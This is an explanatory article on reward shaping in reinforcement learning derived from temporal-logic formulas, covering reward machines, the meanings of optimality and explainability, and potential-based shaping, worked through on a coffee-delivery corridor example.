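# Reward shaping with logical constraints: optimality and explainability in reinforcement learning

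## Rewards, shaping and temporal logic

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The designer decides what to reward. Often the natural choice is a single reward at the end of the task, but an agent may take a long time to earn its first one. So designers add smaller rewards along the way, which is called reward shaping. Over the past decade researchers have begun to derive these extra rewards from formulas of temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, such as "fetch the coffee, then reach the office, and never cross a wet floor". They hope the formula will speed up learning, keep the agent within limits, and help people who can read it understand what the agent has learned. Whether this works depends a good deal on how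 one defines the best behaviour and what counts as understanding it.

### The environment, the policy and the return

The environment is usually modelled as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ after action a in state s, a reward r(s, a, s′), and a discount factor γ, here a number between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. The agent acts according to a policy π(a | s), which gives the probability of each action in each state. It does not know the transition probabilities in advance and has to learn from the results of its actions.

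In a simple example, a robot moves along a corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4. It starts in cell 2 and moves one cell left or right at each step, staying where it is if it bumps into an end wall. It picks up coffee by entering cell 0, where the coffee machine is. If it then carries the coffee into the office in cell 4, it earns a reward of 1 and the episode ends. Nothing else earns a reward. This is the task reward, which measures the policy once training is over. The example simplifies an office grid that *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) used as its running example. Researchers still use the coffee task on that grid, for instance in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026).

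The agent tries to maximise its expected discounted return, where the return is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, each step of delay reduces a reward's value by a tenth. The shortest delivery takes six moves, two to the left and four to the right. The first move's reward is not discounted, so a reward on the sixth is multiplied by 0.9^5 = 0.590.

The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there if it follows its policy: V(s) = E[G | start in s]. The Q-value fixes the first action as well: Q(s, a) = E[G | start in s, take a, then follow the policy]. For an optimal policy the Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation,

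Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ],

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state. An agent that knows these numbers only has to pick the action with the highest one. At the start of the corridor they are 0.590 for left and 0.478 for right, since a first step to the right adds two moves to the trip.

In cell 2, the robot's best move is left if it has no coffee and right if it does. With coffee, the value is 0.9, because the office is only two moves away. The cell number alone therefore doesn't determine the best move or the reward the robot will get. Rewards that depend on the history in this way are called non-Markovian, and a standard MDP can't represent them. The usual solution is to add memory to the state. Here one bit is enough, to record whether the robot has coffee. For longer tasks, the memory can be organised as a reward machine, a small automaton that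 also outputs the rewards.

### Why designers add reward

Q-learning, a basic learning algorithm, keeps a table with an entry for each pair of state and action. After each step it moves one entry part of the way towards r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted best entry of the next state. If every entry starts at zero, the robot learns nothing until the first delivery, because every reward before then is also zero and the updates leave the table unchanged. The first delivery changes only the entry for the last step into the office, and the entries for earlier steps change only in later episodes.

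If the robot chooses left or right by coin toss, it needs 34 moves on average to make its first delivery. In a corridor ten times as long (cells 0 to 40, with the start in cell 20), the average rises to 2,860 moves, although the shortest route grows only from 6 moves to 60. Rewards this rare are called sparse.

A shaping reward F is added to the reward r during training, so that the agent learns from r + F. Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a warehouse robot that has to get from region A to region B. The robot may explore for a very long time if it is rewarded only on arrival, but a reward of minus its distance to B at every step gives it some guidance from the first move. They also note that a designer who writes rewards by hand must decide both what the agent should accomplish and what will help it learn. These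 aims can conflict, because an extra reward may change which policy is best. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) gives the classic method for avoiding this, which is to set F to the discounted change in a potential function that assigns a number to each state.

The recipe leaves the designer to find a good potential function, and logic can help with this. Jiang, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Learning Tasks*, argue that people often have advice they can easily put in words but not in numbers. Their example is a cleaning robot that earns reward for finding rubbish. Rubbish tends to appear where people are, so the advice is "always keep the human in view". Their method takes this advice as a temporal logic formula and turns it into a shaping reward, without anyone having to work out how large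 the bonus should be relative to the task reward.

### Facts, labels and formulas

A formula cannot mention cells or camera images directly. It mentions atomic facts, which are simply true or false at each step, and a labelling function L maps each state to the set of facts that hold there. (Some papers attach the labels to transitions instead. In the corridor this makes no difference.) For the robot, L gives {coffee} in cell 0, {office} in cell 4 and the empty set anywhere else. The shortest delivery, through cells 2, 1, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, becomes the label sequence

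{}, {}, {coffee}, {}, {}, {}, {office}.

The formula applies only to this sequence of labels. Bacchiani (2026) states in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* that a specification can refer to what happens in the environment only through labels. If the coffee sensor is wrong, the formula refers to the wrong events.

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs, combines atomic facts using "and", "or", "not" and operators for time. Four of the time operators appear most often. The examples below are slightly simplified from the safety rules for robot arms that Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026) wrote for their benchmark *SafeManip*.

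| Operator | True at step i when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| always φ (G φ) | φ holds at step i and at every later step | The arm never hits anything: G ¬collision |
| eventually φ (F φ) | φ holds at step i or at some later step | A released object comes to rest: F settled |
| next φ (X φ) | φ holds at step i + 1 | With a plate already in the microwave, no second plate goes in at the next step: X ¬insert |
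| φ until ψ (φ U ψ) | ψ holds at step i or later, and φ holds at every step from i up to that point | The grip stays stable until the arm lets go: stable U released |

Operators can nest. The corridor task, "eventually coffee, and after that eventually office", is written F(coffee ∧ F office). The formula without nesting, F coffee ∧ F office, only requires that both events happen, in either order. A robot that goes to the office first and then stops at the coffee machine satisfies it without delivering anything.

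A formula used in this way is a specification that defines which sequences are acceptable. Under Boolean semantics, a sequence either satisfies the formula or violates it. Some methods instead use robustness, a real number that measures the margin by which a sequence satisfies or violates the formula.

### Safety, liveness and where the sequence ends

A safety formula, such as "never cross a wet floor", requires that something bad never happens, while a liveness formula, such as "eventually deliver the coffee", requires that something good eventually happens. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) makes this distinction precise by treating a property as a set of acceptable infinite sequences. Every sequence that violates a safety property does so at an identifiable point, after which no continuation can repair it. For a liveness property, any finite beginning can be continued into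 an acceptable sequence, so however long the robot has delayed, it can still deliver the coffee.

Many useful formulas are neither safety nor liveness properties. "Stable grip until release" requires that no slip happen before the release (safety) and that the release eventually happen (liveness). Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For a property P, the safety part contains every sequence whose finite beginnings can all be continued into P. The liveness part contains P and every sequence outside the safety part. Their intersection is exactly P. The second part is a liveness property because any finite beginning either can be continued into P or has only continuations outside the safety part.

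The difference affects when a reward designer can penalize failure. The designer can penalize a robot at the step where it enters the wet floor. Over an infinite sequence, however, no step establishes that the robot will never deliver coffee, so the designer can reward delivery but has no point at which to penalize failure to deliver. *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (2026) describes the same contrast between temporal operators. "Eventually" and "until" need a witness in finite time, while "always" holds unless a violation occurs in finite time.

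Most training runs end, though, and LTLf is a version of the logic for these finite sequences. The operators keep their meaning, except that "later" stops at the last step. No policy can satisfy the coffee formula in an episode of five moves. The last step has no successor, so "next" needs a rule for that case. *LeanLTL* (2025), a formalisation of these logics for the proof checker Lean, includes both a strong "next" that is false at the last step and a weak one that is true there.

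Interpreting a formula over finite instead of infinite sequences can change its meaning more than it seems to. Over an infinite sequence, G F door ("always eventually at the door") requires the robot to keep returning to the door. Over a finite sequence, it requires only that the robot be at the door when the episode ends. "Eventually at the door" must hold at every step, including the last, where "eventually" can only mean "now". If the robot is at the door then, the condition holds at every earlier step too. Jothimurugan and colleagues use repeated monitoring of an area as their example of a task for infinite sequences.

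### Three meanings of "optimal"

Papers in this field call a policy optimal in at least three senses:

- It has the highest expected discounted task reward.
- It has the highest probability of satisfying the formula.
- It has the highest expected task reward among the policies that satisfy the formula.

In the plain corridor, the six-move delivery is optimal in all three senses. This changes if the robot has a third action in cell 2, a gamble. With probability 0.7, coffee and office both come true at once and the robot receives the delivery reward; otherwise it breaks down for good. The gamble has an expected return of 0.7, against 0.590 for walking, so it is the best policy for the task reward. Walking is better in the second sense, because it satisfies the formula with certainty and the gamble does so only with probability 0.7. But speed does not matter in the second sense, so a robot that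 paces for an hour before delivering is as good as one that goes straight there. Only the third sense singles out the six-move walk, and only if the formula must be satisfied with certainty. If the designer requires a probability of at least 0.7 instead, the gamble is admissible and is the optimal policy.

Randomness in the environment causes the problem in this example. *Skill Machines* (2022), a method for composing learned skills into temporal-logic tasks, therefore assumes a deterministic environment, so that the policy with the highest reward is also the one most likely to satisfy the formula.

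The first and third senses also differ when the formula is about something other than the task. For example, a formula might require a cleaning robot to keep a human in sight at all times. If it does, rubbish piles up in the other rooms, so the best policy for the task reward breaks the formula. Jiang and colleagues used this example to compare their shaping method with a shield, a filter that blocks any action that could violate the formula. When the formula was imperfect in this way, the robot with shaping still learned the best policy for the task, and the robot with the shield did not. Someone who meant the formula as a hard rule would judge the shield to be better.

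### Three meanings of "explainable"

The term "explainable" is no better defined. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed more than 250 papers and found no consensus even on how to classify them. Three meanings of the term matter for rewards that come from formulas.

People may be able to read a reward that is written as a logical formula. Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that an agent usually receives its reward function as a black box, even though the person who programmed it knew its structure. A formula makes that structure visible to the learner and to anyone who checks its work.

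People can sometimes read the policy itself, as in the corridor, where the policy is to go left without coffee and right with coffee. Saulières lists 54 works whose policies are readable by their form, such as rules, decision trees, equations or short programs. This count somewhat overstates the work on interpretability, since its largest group is 20 works on hierarchical policies, and only 12 of those aim to make policies interpretable. Other methods train an opaque policy first and then fit a readable imitation to it. A formula in the reward does not by itself make the policy readable. If the corridor robot runs on a neural network, its policy is a list of weights, even though its reward is as clear as before.

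Explainability can also mean that people can predict what the agent will do, which has to be tested on people. Their predictions can fail even when the reward is perfectly readable. Someone who knows only that the robot must get coffee and then go to the office would probably expect it to walk. But if the robot maximises discounted reward and the gamble is available, it gambles. To predict that, the person also needs the discount factor and the odds, which are not in the formula.

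Whether logical rewards give policies that are both optimal and explainable depends on which of the three meanings of each word is used. Some combinations are easy to achieve. If "optimal" means most likely to satisfy the formula, and some policy can satisfy it with certainty, then a reader of the formula knows that the optimal robot will deliver the coffee, though not when or by which route. A policy that earns the most task reward and that people can also predict is much harder to achieve.

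## From a formula to an automaton to a reward

The formula F(coffee ∧ F office) is true or false of a whole sequence, but a learning algorithm needs a reward at every step. The standard method starts by translating the formula into an automaton. The designer then puts rewards on the automaton's transitions, which turns it into a reward machine. The agent adds the automaton's state to its own and learns from the combined state with an ordinary algorithm such as Q-learning.

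### Building the automaton

An automaton reads the labels one step at a time, and its state records what still matters about the past for the formula. One way to find the states is to work out which part of the formula remains to be fulfilled after each step. In the corridor task, the whole formula remains until the robot has coffee, even if it visits the office first. After that, only F office remains, and once the robot reaches the office with the coffee, nothing remains. The automaton therefore has three states: "no coffee", "coffee" and "delivered".

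The automaton starts in "no coffee", moves to "coffee" when the robot enters cell 0, and moves to "delivered" when the robot then enters cell 4. It has no transitions back. If coffee and office become true at the same step, as they do when the gamble in cell 2 succeeds, it goes directly from "no coffee" to "delivered". Adding the rule "never cross a wet floor" would add a fourth state, "failed", which the automaton enters the first time the robot steps on a wet floor and never leaves.

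Software can do this translation for any LTLf formula. *LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2019) lists several other languages with such translations, including regular expressions and a temporal logic for describing the past, and proposes the reward machine as a common format for all of them. Having several languages helps because LTLf can't express everything that an automaton can track. For instance, an automaton with two states can track whether the robot has been in the office an even number of times, but no LTLf formula can express this. Formulas about infinite sequences, such as G F door, generally need a different kind of automaton, with a condition on which states recur forever.

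### Adding the automaton to the agent's state

With five cells and three automaton states, the corridor has 15 product states, each a pair of a cell and an automaton state. Only nine can occur. For example, the robot can't be in cell 0 without coffee, because it picks up coffee when it enters. The table gives the value of each possible state under the best policy, with γ = 0.9 and without the gamble.

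| | Cell 0 | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee | – | 0.656 | 0.590 | 0.531 | 0.478 |
| Coffee | 0.729 | 0.810 | 0.900 | 1.000 | – |
| Delivered | – | – | – | – | end |

The values rise towards the left without coffee and towards the right with it. An agent that saw only the cell would have to use one row of values for both cases, and it could deliver the coffee only by choosing actions at random in cells 1 and 2.

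In the product, the problem is an ordinary MDP again. Its transition probabilities are

P′(⟨s′, u′⟩ | ⟨s, u⟩, a) = P(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δ(u, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise,

where u is the automaton's state, δ its transition function and L the labelling function. The automaton adds no randomness of its own. The agent doesn't have to know P or build the product in advance. It runs the automaton alongside the environment and updates u after each step. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that any algorithm guaranteed to find an optimal policy in an MDP will therefore also find one here.

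Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, tested what happens when the agent can't see this extra state. Their agent moves on a grid and has to step on the letters A, B, C and D in order. Stepping on C is correct after B but ends the task in failure if done before B, so the same move from the same square can have opposite results. Over 1,000 training episodes, agents that could see the state of the program monitoring the task learned to complete it, but agents that received only the program's rewards did not learn it reliably. Some of the agents that could see the state also earned small rewards for completing each stage, but the others succeeded without them.

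The automaton's state can also help an agent satisfy constraints. Quint, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, trained simulated robots on 12 tasks in Safety Gym, a set of environments with hazards to avoid. All the robots received the same type of penalty for touching a hazard, but only some also received the state of an automaton that tracked how close the nearest hazard was. Those robots had fewer violations at the end of training in 9 of the 12 tasks and a higher return in 7. The robots' sensors already detected the hazards, so the automaton probably helped more by summarising the danger than by supplying memory.

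### Putting rewards on the transitions

Toro Icarte and colleagues define a simple reward machine by five components, ⟨U, u₀, T, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩:

- U is a finite set of states in which the task is still running, and u₀ is the one in which it starts.
- T is a finite set of terminal states, which end the episode.
- δᵤ gives the next state, from the current state and the set of facts that hold at this step.
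- δᵣ gives a reward, from the same two inputs.

For the corridor, U contains "no coffee" and "coffee", T contains "delivered", and δᵣ is 1 for a move into "delivered" and 0 otherwise. In the general version, δᵣ assigns each machine state a complete reward function over environment states and actions, so the reward can also depend on details such as the energy a movement uses. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* defines the machine with an accepting state for success and a rejecting state for failure the agent can't recover from. Some researchers learn the machine from data instead of deriving it from a formula.

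Camacho and colleagues derive the rewards automatically. The designer attaches a reward r to a formula φ, and the machine gives r at every step at which the history so far satisfies φ. This can happen more often than the designer expects. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, F(coffee ∧ F office) stays true, so the machine would give the reward again at every later step if the episode didn't end there. In their coffee task, Camacho and colleagues added a clause that allows the robot to reach the office with coffee only at the last step. If the designer attaches a reward to "never on a wet floor", the machine gives it at every step until the first violation, which encourages the robot to take longer.

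The designer can also reward progress by hand, such as with a bonus of 0.2 for getting coffee. The best policy depends on whether the bonus is attached to the cell or to the transition. If the robot earns 0.2 whenever it is in cell 0, its best policy is to go there and bump into the end wall forever. This earns 0.2 · (0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 1.8, while a delivery earns 0.18 + 0.590 = 0.770. Any such bonus above about 0.073 makes staying at the coffee machine better than delivering. If the bonus is on the transition from "no coffee" to "coffee", the robot can earn it only once per episode, because the automaton has no way back to "no coffee". Waiting at the machine then earns 0.18, so delivery is again the best policy.

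Even a bonus that the robot can earn only once may change which policy is best. Without a bonus, the gamble in cell 2 has a higher return than walking. A successful gamble skips the "coffee" state, so it never earns the bonus. Walking passes through that state and earns the bonus, which raises its return to 0.770, above the gamble's 0.7. Potentials computed from the reward machine avoid this problem.

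### Getting more from each step

Because the reward machine is a known program, the agent can compute what it would have done from any of its states. Toro Icarte and colleagues use this to learn more from each move. After the agent takes action a and moves from s to s′, the learner receives one experience for every machine state ū in U, whichever one the machine was really in:

from ⟨s, ū⟩, action a leads to ⟨s′, δᵤ(ū, L(s′))⟩ with reward δᵣ(ū, L(s′)).

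They call this counterfactual experience. Suppose the robot enters the office without coffee. It receives no reward, but the learner also replays the step as if the machine had been in state "coffee", where the same step is a delivery with a reward of 1. This raises the Q-value for moving right in cell 3 with coffee before the robot has ever picked any up. A robot that moves by coin toss takes 14 moves on average to first enter the office and 34 to make its first delivery.

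The method works with algorithms that can learn from experience the current policy did not generate, such as Q-learning. Tabular Q-learning still converges to an optimal policy, because the environment behaves the same way whatever state the machine is in. This assumption could fail if the designer leaves something out of the environment state. For example, if carrying coffee slowed the robot and the environment state did not include its load, the replayed steps would be wrong.

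Another way to use the machine is to turn each transition into a subtask. In the corridor, one policy learns to get from "no coffee" to "coffee" and another learns to get from "coffee" to "delivered", while a higher-level policy chooses among the subtasks. Each subtask policy receives a bonus if the machine makes the intended transition and a penalty if it makes a different one. Toro Icarte and colleagues warn that this method can converge to a suboptimal policy, because each subtask policy is trained without regard to what comes after it. In an office with two coffee machines, the robot learns to go to the nearer one, even if using the other would make the whole trip shorter.

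Jothimurugan and colleagues describe a worse case, in which a robot has to visit either of two corners of a warehouse and then go to region B, but one of the corners has no direct path to B. A robot that learns the way to that corner first may get stuck. Their algorithm, DiRL, trains a policy for each leg, estimates how often each policy succeeds, and looks for the route with the highest product of success probabilities. It doesn't guarantee an optimal policy, but it outperformed earlier methods on simulated pick-and-place tasks for a robot arm, using fewer than 400,000 samples.

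### The first experiments

Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced reward machines in 2018, together with an algorithm called QRM. Like counterfactual experience, QRM replays each step in every machine state, but it keeps a separate Q-function for each state. With tables, the two methods are equivalent. With neural networks, QRM needs one network per machine state, and Toro Icarte and colleagues later found that a single network for all states did slightly better.

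A year after the first paper, Camacho and colleagues used the same three environments, tasks and reward machines to compare QRM with Q-learning.

| Environment | Tasks | Learner | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office grid | 4: deliver coffee, mail or both, or patrol, without stepping on decorations | Table | 20,000 |
| Grid based on the game Minecraft | 10: collect materials and make objects from them | Table | 600,000 |
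| Water World, a box of moving balls | 10: touch balls of certain colours, sometimes in order | Neural network | 2 million |

Each method ran 30 times per environment, and its reward was measured as a fraction of the best possible. QRM did much better than Q-learning in all three environments. The Q-learning agent also received the machine's state, so memory alone can't explain the difference.

Part of QRM's advantage, however, came from training on several tasks at once. The Q-learning agent kept a separate Q-function for each task and updated only the current one, while QRM used every step to update its estimates for all the tasks. With ten tasks this is a large advantage, and the comparison does not show how much QRM gains on a single task. Toro Icarte and colleagues later added experiments on single tasks and on continuous control, and again found that learners do better when they use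 the machine's structure.

Camacho and colleagues also tried adding potentials computed from the machine. These improved QRM further in the two grid worlds but not in Water World, the only environment that needed a neural network.

### Large automata and parallel tasks

The automaton can be much larger than the formula. For LTLf, Camacho and colleagues give a worst-case size that is double-exponential in the length of the formula. For example, 2^(2^n) exceeds four billion at n = 5. They note that translation tools work well in practice, but combining even simple formulas can produce a large machine. If the designer attaches rewards to several formulas, the combined machine's size can be the product of the individual automata's sizes. Ten independent errands, each with three states like the coffee task, need 3^10 = 59,049 states.

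*A Reward-Petri-Net Interpretation of Temporal Behavior Trees* (Schmeil, Waxenegger-Wilfing and Schirmer, 2026) avoids listing all these states by using a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places. Each errand has its own small part of the net, where a token marks its progress, so ten errands need ten parts. The designer writes a tree whose leaves are temporal formulas and whose branches say whether to do the subtasks in sequence, in parallel or as alternatives. A program then turns the tree into a net that gives rewards. This shortens the description but leaves the learner's problem as large as before, because the agent's state now includes the positions of all the tokens.

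Schmeil and colleagues tested the method in MiniGrid, a family of grid worlds with keys, locked doors and obstacles. In the harder mazes, plain agents, which were rewarded only at the end, failed to learn. With rewards from the net, larger for later subgoals, agents learned a stable policy in about 500 episodes in the easiest environment and about 3,000 to 13,000 in the others. These figures are averages over only five runs. Agents that could see the net but were rewarded only at the end also did better than the plain agents, though less consistently, so part of the benefit again came from memory.

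If the agent irreparably violates a safety rule, the net resets that part of the task and lets the agent try again, at a penalty of 1% of the reward for completing that part. This helps with exploration, but an agent can break an "always" rule and still get credit for the whole task. Schmeil and colleagues give an example of this. Their proof that the net matches the specification covers only formulas that can't be irreparably violated, such as "eventually coffee".

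### Counting

A finite automaton can't count without limit. Suppose the robot has to ring a bell once for every person it meets on the way and then ring for nobody else. A designer can write an automaton with enough states to count up to three people, or up to a hundred, but no finite automaton works for every number. The Runtime Monitoring Language that Donnelly and colleagues use has variables, so a specification can store the number and count down from it.

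In the test, the letter A shows a number N from 1 to 10, and the agent must then visit B and C once each and D exactly N times. The test compared the new monitors with counting reward automata, an earlier extension of reward machines that has counters but must list every possible input in advance. The automata covered values of N up to 3 and failed above that, while agents with the new monitors learned the task for all ten values.

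This result mainly shows that the new monitors are more convenient, because ten is finite and someone could have written a longer automaton to cover it. Up to N = 3, the counting automata with counterfactual experience learned faster than the new monitors, which didn't use it. Unlimited counting can also make the number of product states infinite, in which case tabular Q-learning is no longer guaranteed to converge.

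### Formulas about numbers

A different limit concerns the atomic facts. "The robot is at the shelf and holds a box lighter than 10 kilos" is a single true-or-false fact for the automaton, and someone has to write the code that decides when it is true. Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026), in *Do It for HER*, let the designer put the condition directly into the formula, for example as

F((x − a)² + (y − b)² < r²),

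which requires the robot to come within distance r of the point (a, b). At each step, a general-purpose solver checks whether the inequality holds, so it does the job of the labelling function. A program replaces each such condition with a letter, which leaves an ordinary LTLf formula to translate into an automaton. To make this possible, Olivieri and colleagues leave out conditions that compare a variable with its own value at the next step. The temporal part of the language therefore becomes no more powerful than before.

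The coordinates in the formula also make it easier to use hindsight experience replay, a method for learning from failed attempts. If the robot aims for one point and ends up at another, the learner replays the attempt as if the second point had been the goal. Olivieri and colleagues combine this with counterfactual experience, so that each attempt also counts as an attempt from other automaton states.

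They tested the combination of hindsight replay and counterfactual experience on a simulated car. In the hardest of four tasks, the car had to pass two checkpoints in either order and then park in a particular spot at the right angle. Across 20 runs per method, only the combination learned a successful policy; neither technique was enough by itself. On a simulated robot arm, the differences were smaller, and no method was best throughout.

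### Keeping more detail about progress

An automaton keeps only the information about the past that the formula requires. This makes learning easier but hides differences between ways of doing the task. For "get key A and key B, in either order", the automaton ends up in the same state whichever key the agent collects first. *Live LTL Progress Tracking* (Brindise, Langbort and Ornik, 2026) instead records whether each part of the formula is true, false or still open at each step, which preserves the order in which the agent collected the keys.

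The automaton for the formula G(α → X β), which means "whenever α holds, β holds at the next step", has four states. The formula has five parts, counting the whole formula as one, so Brindise and colleagues' method allows up to 3^5 = 243 combinations for a single time step. The designer could use these combinations to reward an agent for finding new ways to do a task, or to compare how two agents did it. But a larger state also gives the learner more to explore, and Brindise and colleagues have not yet trained an agent with their method.

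### Language-model agents

Agents built on language models also have to carry out tasks in the right order, but so far temporal logic has been used more to check these agents than to generate rewards for training them. *LogicGuard* (2025) identifies two lines of earlier work, one that translates natural-language instructions into formulas and another that uses such formulas to block unsafe actions while the agent is running. *LogicGuard* adds a critic that evaluates an agent's whole trajectory against temporal-logic constraints on safety and performance.

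*When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) reports a preliminary training experiment that comes closer to the methods above. The reward depends on an automaton that the agent cannot see. The agent is a language model that receives each step as output from a software tool and answers with a single action, without writing out its reasoning. With PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, the model improved on a simpler control task where a more basic algorithm had stagnated. On a task that required a running count, it learned the local part but did not learn to keep the count before the training budget ran out.

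Reward alone did not give this model the memory that a product MDP supplies. Including the automaton's state in the prompt would be a natural remedy. However, the experiment was stricter than ordinary use, because an agent that can write out its reasoning could also write down the count.

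## Adding reward without changing the optimal policy

A badly designed bonus can stop an agent from finishing its task. In the best-known case, *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around the starting point, because it could collect reward on the part of each lap that led towards the goal and ride the rest without being penalized.

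The corridor robot has the same problem if it gets a bonus of 0.3 every time it enters cell 0 from cell 1. It can pace between the two cells and collect the bonus on every second move, which is worth

0.3 · (0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + …) = 1.421.

A delivery earns the bonus once and then the task reward, for a total of 0.270 + 0.590 = 0.860. A robot that learns perfectly from these rewards will never deliver the coffee. The same is true for any bonus above about 0.154.

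### The invariance theorem

The bicycle could profit from circling only because riding away was free. If riding away had cost as much as riding closer earned, a lap would have brought nothing. Ng and colleagues turned this idea into a general rule. The designer chooses a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to each state, and adds the shaping reward

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the task reward. The theorem states that this leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever potentials the designer chooses.

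To prove it, add up the discounted shaping rewards over the first T steps of any sequence of states:

Σ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), with t running from 0 to T − 1.

Each step credits the potential of the state it enters, and the next step subtracts exactly the same amount, so only the first and last terms survive. If the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1, the last term shrinks to zero as T grows. What remains is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent starts. Every policy's return shifts by this same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. For the Q-values,

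Q_shaped(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

The subtracted number is the same for every action in a state, so the best action stays the best. A policy that falls 0.05 short of the optimum before shaping also falls 0.05 short after it. Jiang and colleagues proved a similar result for agents that maximise average rather than discounted reward.

In the corridor, the designer can attach potentials to the three automaton states: 0 for "no coffee", 0.5 for "coffee" and 0 for "delivered". The shortest delivery then earns these shaping rewards:

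| Move | Automaton | Shaping reward | After discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stays in "no coffee" | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | "no coffee" to "coffee" | 0.9 · 0.5 − 0 = 0.45 | 0.405 |
| 3 to 5 | stays in "coffee" | 0.9 · 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.05 each | −0.110 in total |
| 6 | "coffee" to "delivered" | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | −0.295 |

These shaping rewards sum to 0. A robot that picks up the coffee and then paces forever also earns 0.405 at first, but it loses 0.05 on every later move. After discounting, those losses total −0.405, so its shaping rewards also sum to 0. Delivery is therefore still worth 0.590 and pacing is worth nothing. The gamble from cell 2 keeps its value of 0.7 because it never enters the "coffee" state. It remains better than walking, whereas the one-off coffee bonus of 0.2 had made walking better.

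The theorem also has a converse, which Bahrpeyma (2026) restates in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. Among shaping rewards that depend only on the state, the action and the next state, only those of the potential form preserve the optimal policies for all transition probabilities and task rewards. (Rescaling all rewards by a positive constant also preserves them.) A designer who knows enough about a particular environment may still be able to use other shaping rewards safely. For instance, the one-off bonus of 0.2 is harmless in the corridor without the gamble.

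*ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021) uses one of these. Its agent gets a bonus for completing simple instructions, such as "go to the red ball", on the way to a harder one. Each simple instruction earns a bonus at most once per episode, which rules out loops. If the agent completes the harder task, the program subtracts all the bonuses, adjusted for discounting, from the final reward. In the corridor, a coffee bonus of 0.2 would reduce the delivery reward from 1 to 0.695, and the return would again be 0.590. The robot would keep the bonus only if it failed to deliver. Unlike potentials, this method works only if the bonus is small enough. Above about 0.656, fetching the coffee and then stopping gives a higher return than delivering it.

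### Where an episode ends

The proof holds only if the last term, γᵀΦ(s_T), vanishes. In an episode that ends after T steps, this requires the final state to have zero potential. Otherwise, the return shifts by an amount that depends on how and when the episode ended, which can change the ranking of policies.

A designer could easily make this mistake, because it seems natural to give the goal state, "delivered", the highest potential. Suppose its potential is 1 and the starting state's is 0. Shaping then adds 0.9⁶ = 0.531 to the return from a delivery, raising it from 0.590 to 1.122. Suppose the robot can also end the episode in another final state, which has potential 0, for a return of 0.8. Shaping leaves that return unchanged, so this ending is better than a delivery before shaping but worse afterwards.

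The usual remedy is to set the potential of every terminal state to zero. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, include states where a time limit ends a training episode early. They also point out that adding a constant c to every reward can cause the same problem. This amounts to giving every state the potential c/(γ − 1), so it doesn't change the optimal policy if the task never ends. In the corridor, however, adding 0.2 per step makes endless pacing worth 2.0 and a delivery only 1.528.

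*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) describes a drawback of zero terminal potentials. If the only task reward is for reaching the goal, all episodes that miss the goal get the same return. In the corridor, a robot that runs out of time while holding the coffee gets a total of 0, the same as a robot that never moved, because it loses the 0.405 it earned for the coffee by the end of the episode. The paper's method therefore allows nonzero terminal potentials, giving up the guarantee for a stronger effect on learning speed.

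### Potentials from a reward machine

The theorem allows any potential, so the designer still has to find one that helps. Ng and colleagues suggest approximating the optimal value function V*. If the designer knew V* and used it as Φ, the best action in every state would earn a total reward of 0, and every other action would earn less. At the start of the corridor, moving left would earn 0.9 · 0.656 − 0.590 = 0 and moving right 0.9 · 0.531 − 0.590 = −0.112. The robot could then find the best move by looking one step ahead, without any training.

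A rough approximation may be enough. Ng and colleagues tested one on a grid where the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal. Their potential depended only on how many of these subgoals the agent had completed. A reward machine can provide this kind of potential for any formula it can track, because its states record progress.

Camacho and colleagues compute the potentials automatically. They treat the reward machine as a small MDP in which the agent can choose any transition it likes, as if the environment put nothing in its way. They then use value iteration, a standard algorithm that starts with v(q) = 0 for every machine state q and repeatedly applies

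v(q) ← max [reward of the transition + γ · v(next machine state)]

until the values stop changing. The maximum runs over the transitions that leave q. This takes no training data, since the machine is known in advance.

Their example is the coffee task on the office grid, where the robot must also avoid decorations. With γ = 0.9, "coffee" has a value of 1, because one transition completes the task. "No coffee" has a value of 0.9, and "delivered" and "failed" both have a value of 0. Camacho and colleagues set the potential to the negative of the value, Φ(s, q) = −v(q), and explain that the negation encourages the agent to move towards completing the task. The table shows the resulting shaping rewards alongside those with the opposite sign.

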